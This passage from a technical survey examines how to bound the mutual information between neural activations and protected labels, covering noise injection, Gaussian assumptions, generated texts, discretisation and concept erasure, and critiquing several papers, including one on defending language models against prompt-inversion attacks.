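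Some distributions can require fewer samples than the worst case. In the earlier paper on information flow, estimating I(X;Z′) to within about 0.8 nats required four billion samples in theory, but four million were enough in practice. However, the widest hidden layer in that network had only ten neurons, while BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and an error of 0.8 nats would still exceed the entropy of a binary label.

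### Noise as a training penalty

The identity has been more useful for training encoders than for certifying them. Moyer and colleagues bound I(X;Z′|C) from below with a decoder that reconstructs the input from the representation and the label. Their formula contains H(X|C), a constant that is unknown for real data. It can be dropped during training, but it is needed to compute a numerical bound. On a census dataset, an adversary predicted gender from their representation with 77.6% accuracy, compared with about 88% for two earlier methods. This is a clear improvement, but it is still above the 67.5% accuracy of always guessing the majority label.

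Gupta and colleagues replace the decoder with a contrastive lower bound, so they don't need to model the input. They also prove that an upper bound on I(C;Z′) limits how much any decision rule based on Z′ can favour one group over another. On the same census data and on a set of health records, their method gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than five earlier methods. One of those five penalised a bound on I(X;Z′) without subtracting anything, and it did well only when the fairness requirement was strict.

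In most of their experiments, however, Gupta and colleagues subtracted the lower bound twice because this worked better. The resulting penalty would not be an upper bound on I(C;Z′) even if the averages were exact.

An earlier evaluation missed information about the protected attribute in the deterministic representations of some adversarially trained encoders. A classifier could not predict the attribute from the original representations, but a similar or simpler one predicted it easily after each coordinate was rescaled to a standard mean and variance.

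### Noise in recent work on language models

Several papers from 2026 add noise to protect what a network releases. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) adds Gaussian or Laplace noise to text embeddings and measures how much of the text an attacker can reconstruct. Laplace noise protected the text better than Gaussian noise at every privacy setting. The reconstruction results depend on the attacker, whereas a bound on I(X;Z′) would cover every attacker who sees only the noisy embedding. *CREDIT* (2026), a paper on detecting copied neural networks, proves such a bound for a network's output with Gaussian noise.

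*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh, 2026) considers a device that runs the first layers of a language model and sends the activations to a server, which may try to recover the user's prompt. Adding a deterministic correction δ(h) to an activation h leaves the mutual information unchanged if the map from h to h + δ(h) is invertible, which is always true when δ changes more slowly than h. Independent noise can reduce the information, but the researchers wanted to avoid random outputs.

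A fixed adversary can be misleading. In their experiments, corrections of this kind reduced the accuracy of the adversary used in training to about 50%, but a newly trained attacker recovered more than 85% of the tokens.

### Assuming a family of densities

Researchers can also leave the activation alone and assume that p(z|c) belongs to a known family. If they stipulate a Gaussian with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c for each label, they can evaluate the density anywhere and estimate I(C;Z) directly. A closed-form upper bound is also available, from the KL-to-marginal bound with the best Gaussian q:

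I(C;Z) ≤ ½ ln|Σ| − ½ Σ p(c) ln|Σ_c|

Inside the determinant bars, Σ without a subscript is the covariance of all the activations together. For two equally common labels whose activations have mean 0 and variances of 1 and 9, the bound is ½ ln(5/3) = 0.255 nats. If the activations in each class are Gaussian and the classes share a covariance, an eraser that makes the class means equal removes all information about the label, because the bound is then zero.

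These results follow exactly from the assumption, so they are only as reliable as the assumption is. In the earlier example with five narrow clusters, the formula would give zero even though the label is fully readable. Estimating μ_c and Σ_c from data adds the errors of a fitted density.

The assumption gives a lower limit on the entropy within each label, which samples alone cannot provide. Adding noise gives such a limit without any assumption about the activations, because Z′ has at least as much entropy as the noise.

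### Generating the texts

A language model can generate texts from a separate prompt for each label, for example one prompt for biographies of women and one for biographies of men. The probability of a text is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, given the prompt and the preceding tokens:

P(x|c) = Π P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, prompt for c)

The researcher scores each text under both prompts, using the same sampling settings that generated it, and averages the two probabilities, weighted by the label frequencies, to get P(x). The average of log[P(x|c)/P(x)] over many generated texts is an unbiased estimate of I(C;X). By the data-processing inequality, I(C;X) is an upper bound on I(C;Z) for every activation Z computed from the text. Brekelmans and colleagues similarly use simulated images, because the generator provides a density that real photographs lack.

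But I(C;X) is the same before and after erasure. As a bound, it is useful only if the label is hard to infer from the texts. Suppose each token adds an average of 0.05 nats to the log-odds in favour of the correct prompt. Over 200 tokens this comes to 10 nats, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. Most texts would then be enough to identify the label almost with certainty, so the bound would be of little use.

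Generating texts provides unlimited samples, which could tighten the bounds for noisy activations. But the density p(z′|c) is still an average over an enormous number of possible texts, so the exponential sample requirement can remain. Any result would also apply only to texts generated by that model with those prompts and sampling settings, not to biographies written by people.

### Discretising the activations

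If we round an activation, or replace it with the number of the nearest cluster, we get a variable T with finitely many values, which has probabilities P(t|c) instead of densities. These probabilities are still unknown, but we can estimate them well by counting if T has few values.

For example, suppose a system releases only which of 100 clusters an activation belongs to, and the researcher defined the clusters using other texts. With 400,000 labelled texts and a binary label that is nearly independent of the cluster, the mutual information estimated from the counts is too high by about 99/800,000 = 0.00012 nats on average. The estimate is an upper bound in expectation when the sample has the true label frequencies, by the same convexity argument as for noisy activations. With 65,536 clusters, the excess would be about 0.08 nats.

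A reader who sees only T learns at most ln 100 = 4.6 nats about the whole text. This limit does not apply to the original activation, from which a reader may learn much more.

Noorbakhsh and colleagues use discretisation to bound the information in language-model activations without estimating any probabilities. Their adapters compress each token's activation into r numbers between −B and B. At precision ε, the entropy of these numbers is at most r ln(2B/ε), which also caps the information they carry about the token. The smallest r in their experiments is 256, so the cap would be 256 bits even if each number could take only two values. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most 15 bits, so the theorem, though correct, does not limit token recovery at these sizes.

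The researchers argue that the narrow layer must lose information because it maps many dimensions to fewer. But the layer, like a linear eraser, can still give a different output for every token that actually occurs. They measured drops of 15 to 35 percentage points in the recovery of sensitive tokens, which are evidence about particular attacks.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* assumes a finite set of representations with known probabilities. In this setting, an eraser can reduce the mutual information between its output and the label to exactly zero. In the paper's simplest example, two labels each have two possible vectors. The eraser maps one vector from each label to one output and the other two vectors to a second output. If vectors that share an output are equally common within their labels, the output is independent of the label but still distinguishes the two vectors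 within each label.

This assumption is natural for a fixed list of word embeddings, where the list can be the whole population. But in the paper's experiments on word embeddings and on GPT-4 embeddings of online comments, the researchers estimated the distributions with kernel densities. The guarantee of zero information holds for the distributions supplied to the method, so on these datasets it is only as reliable as the estimates.
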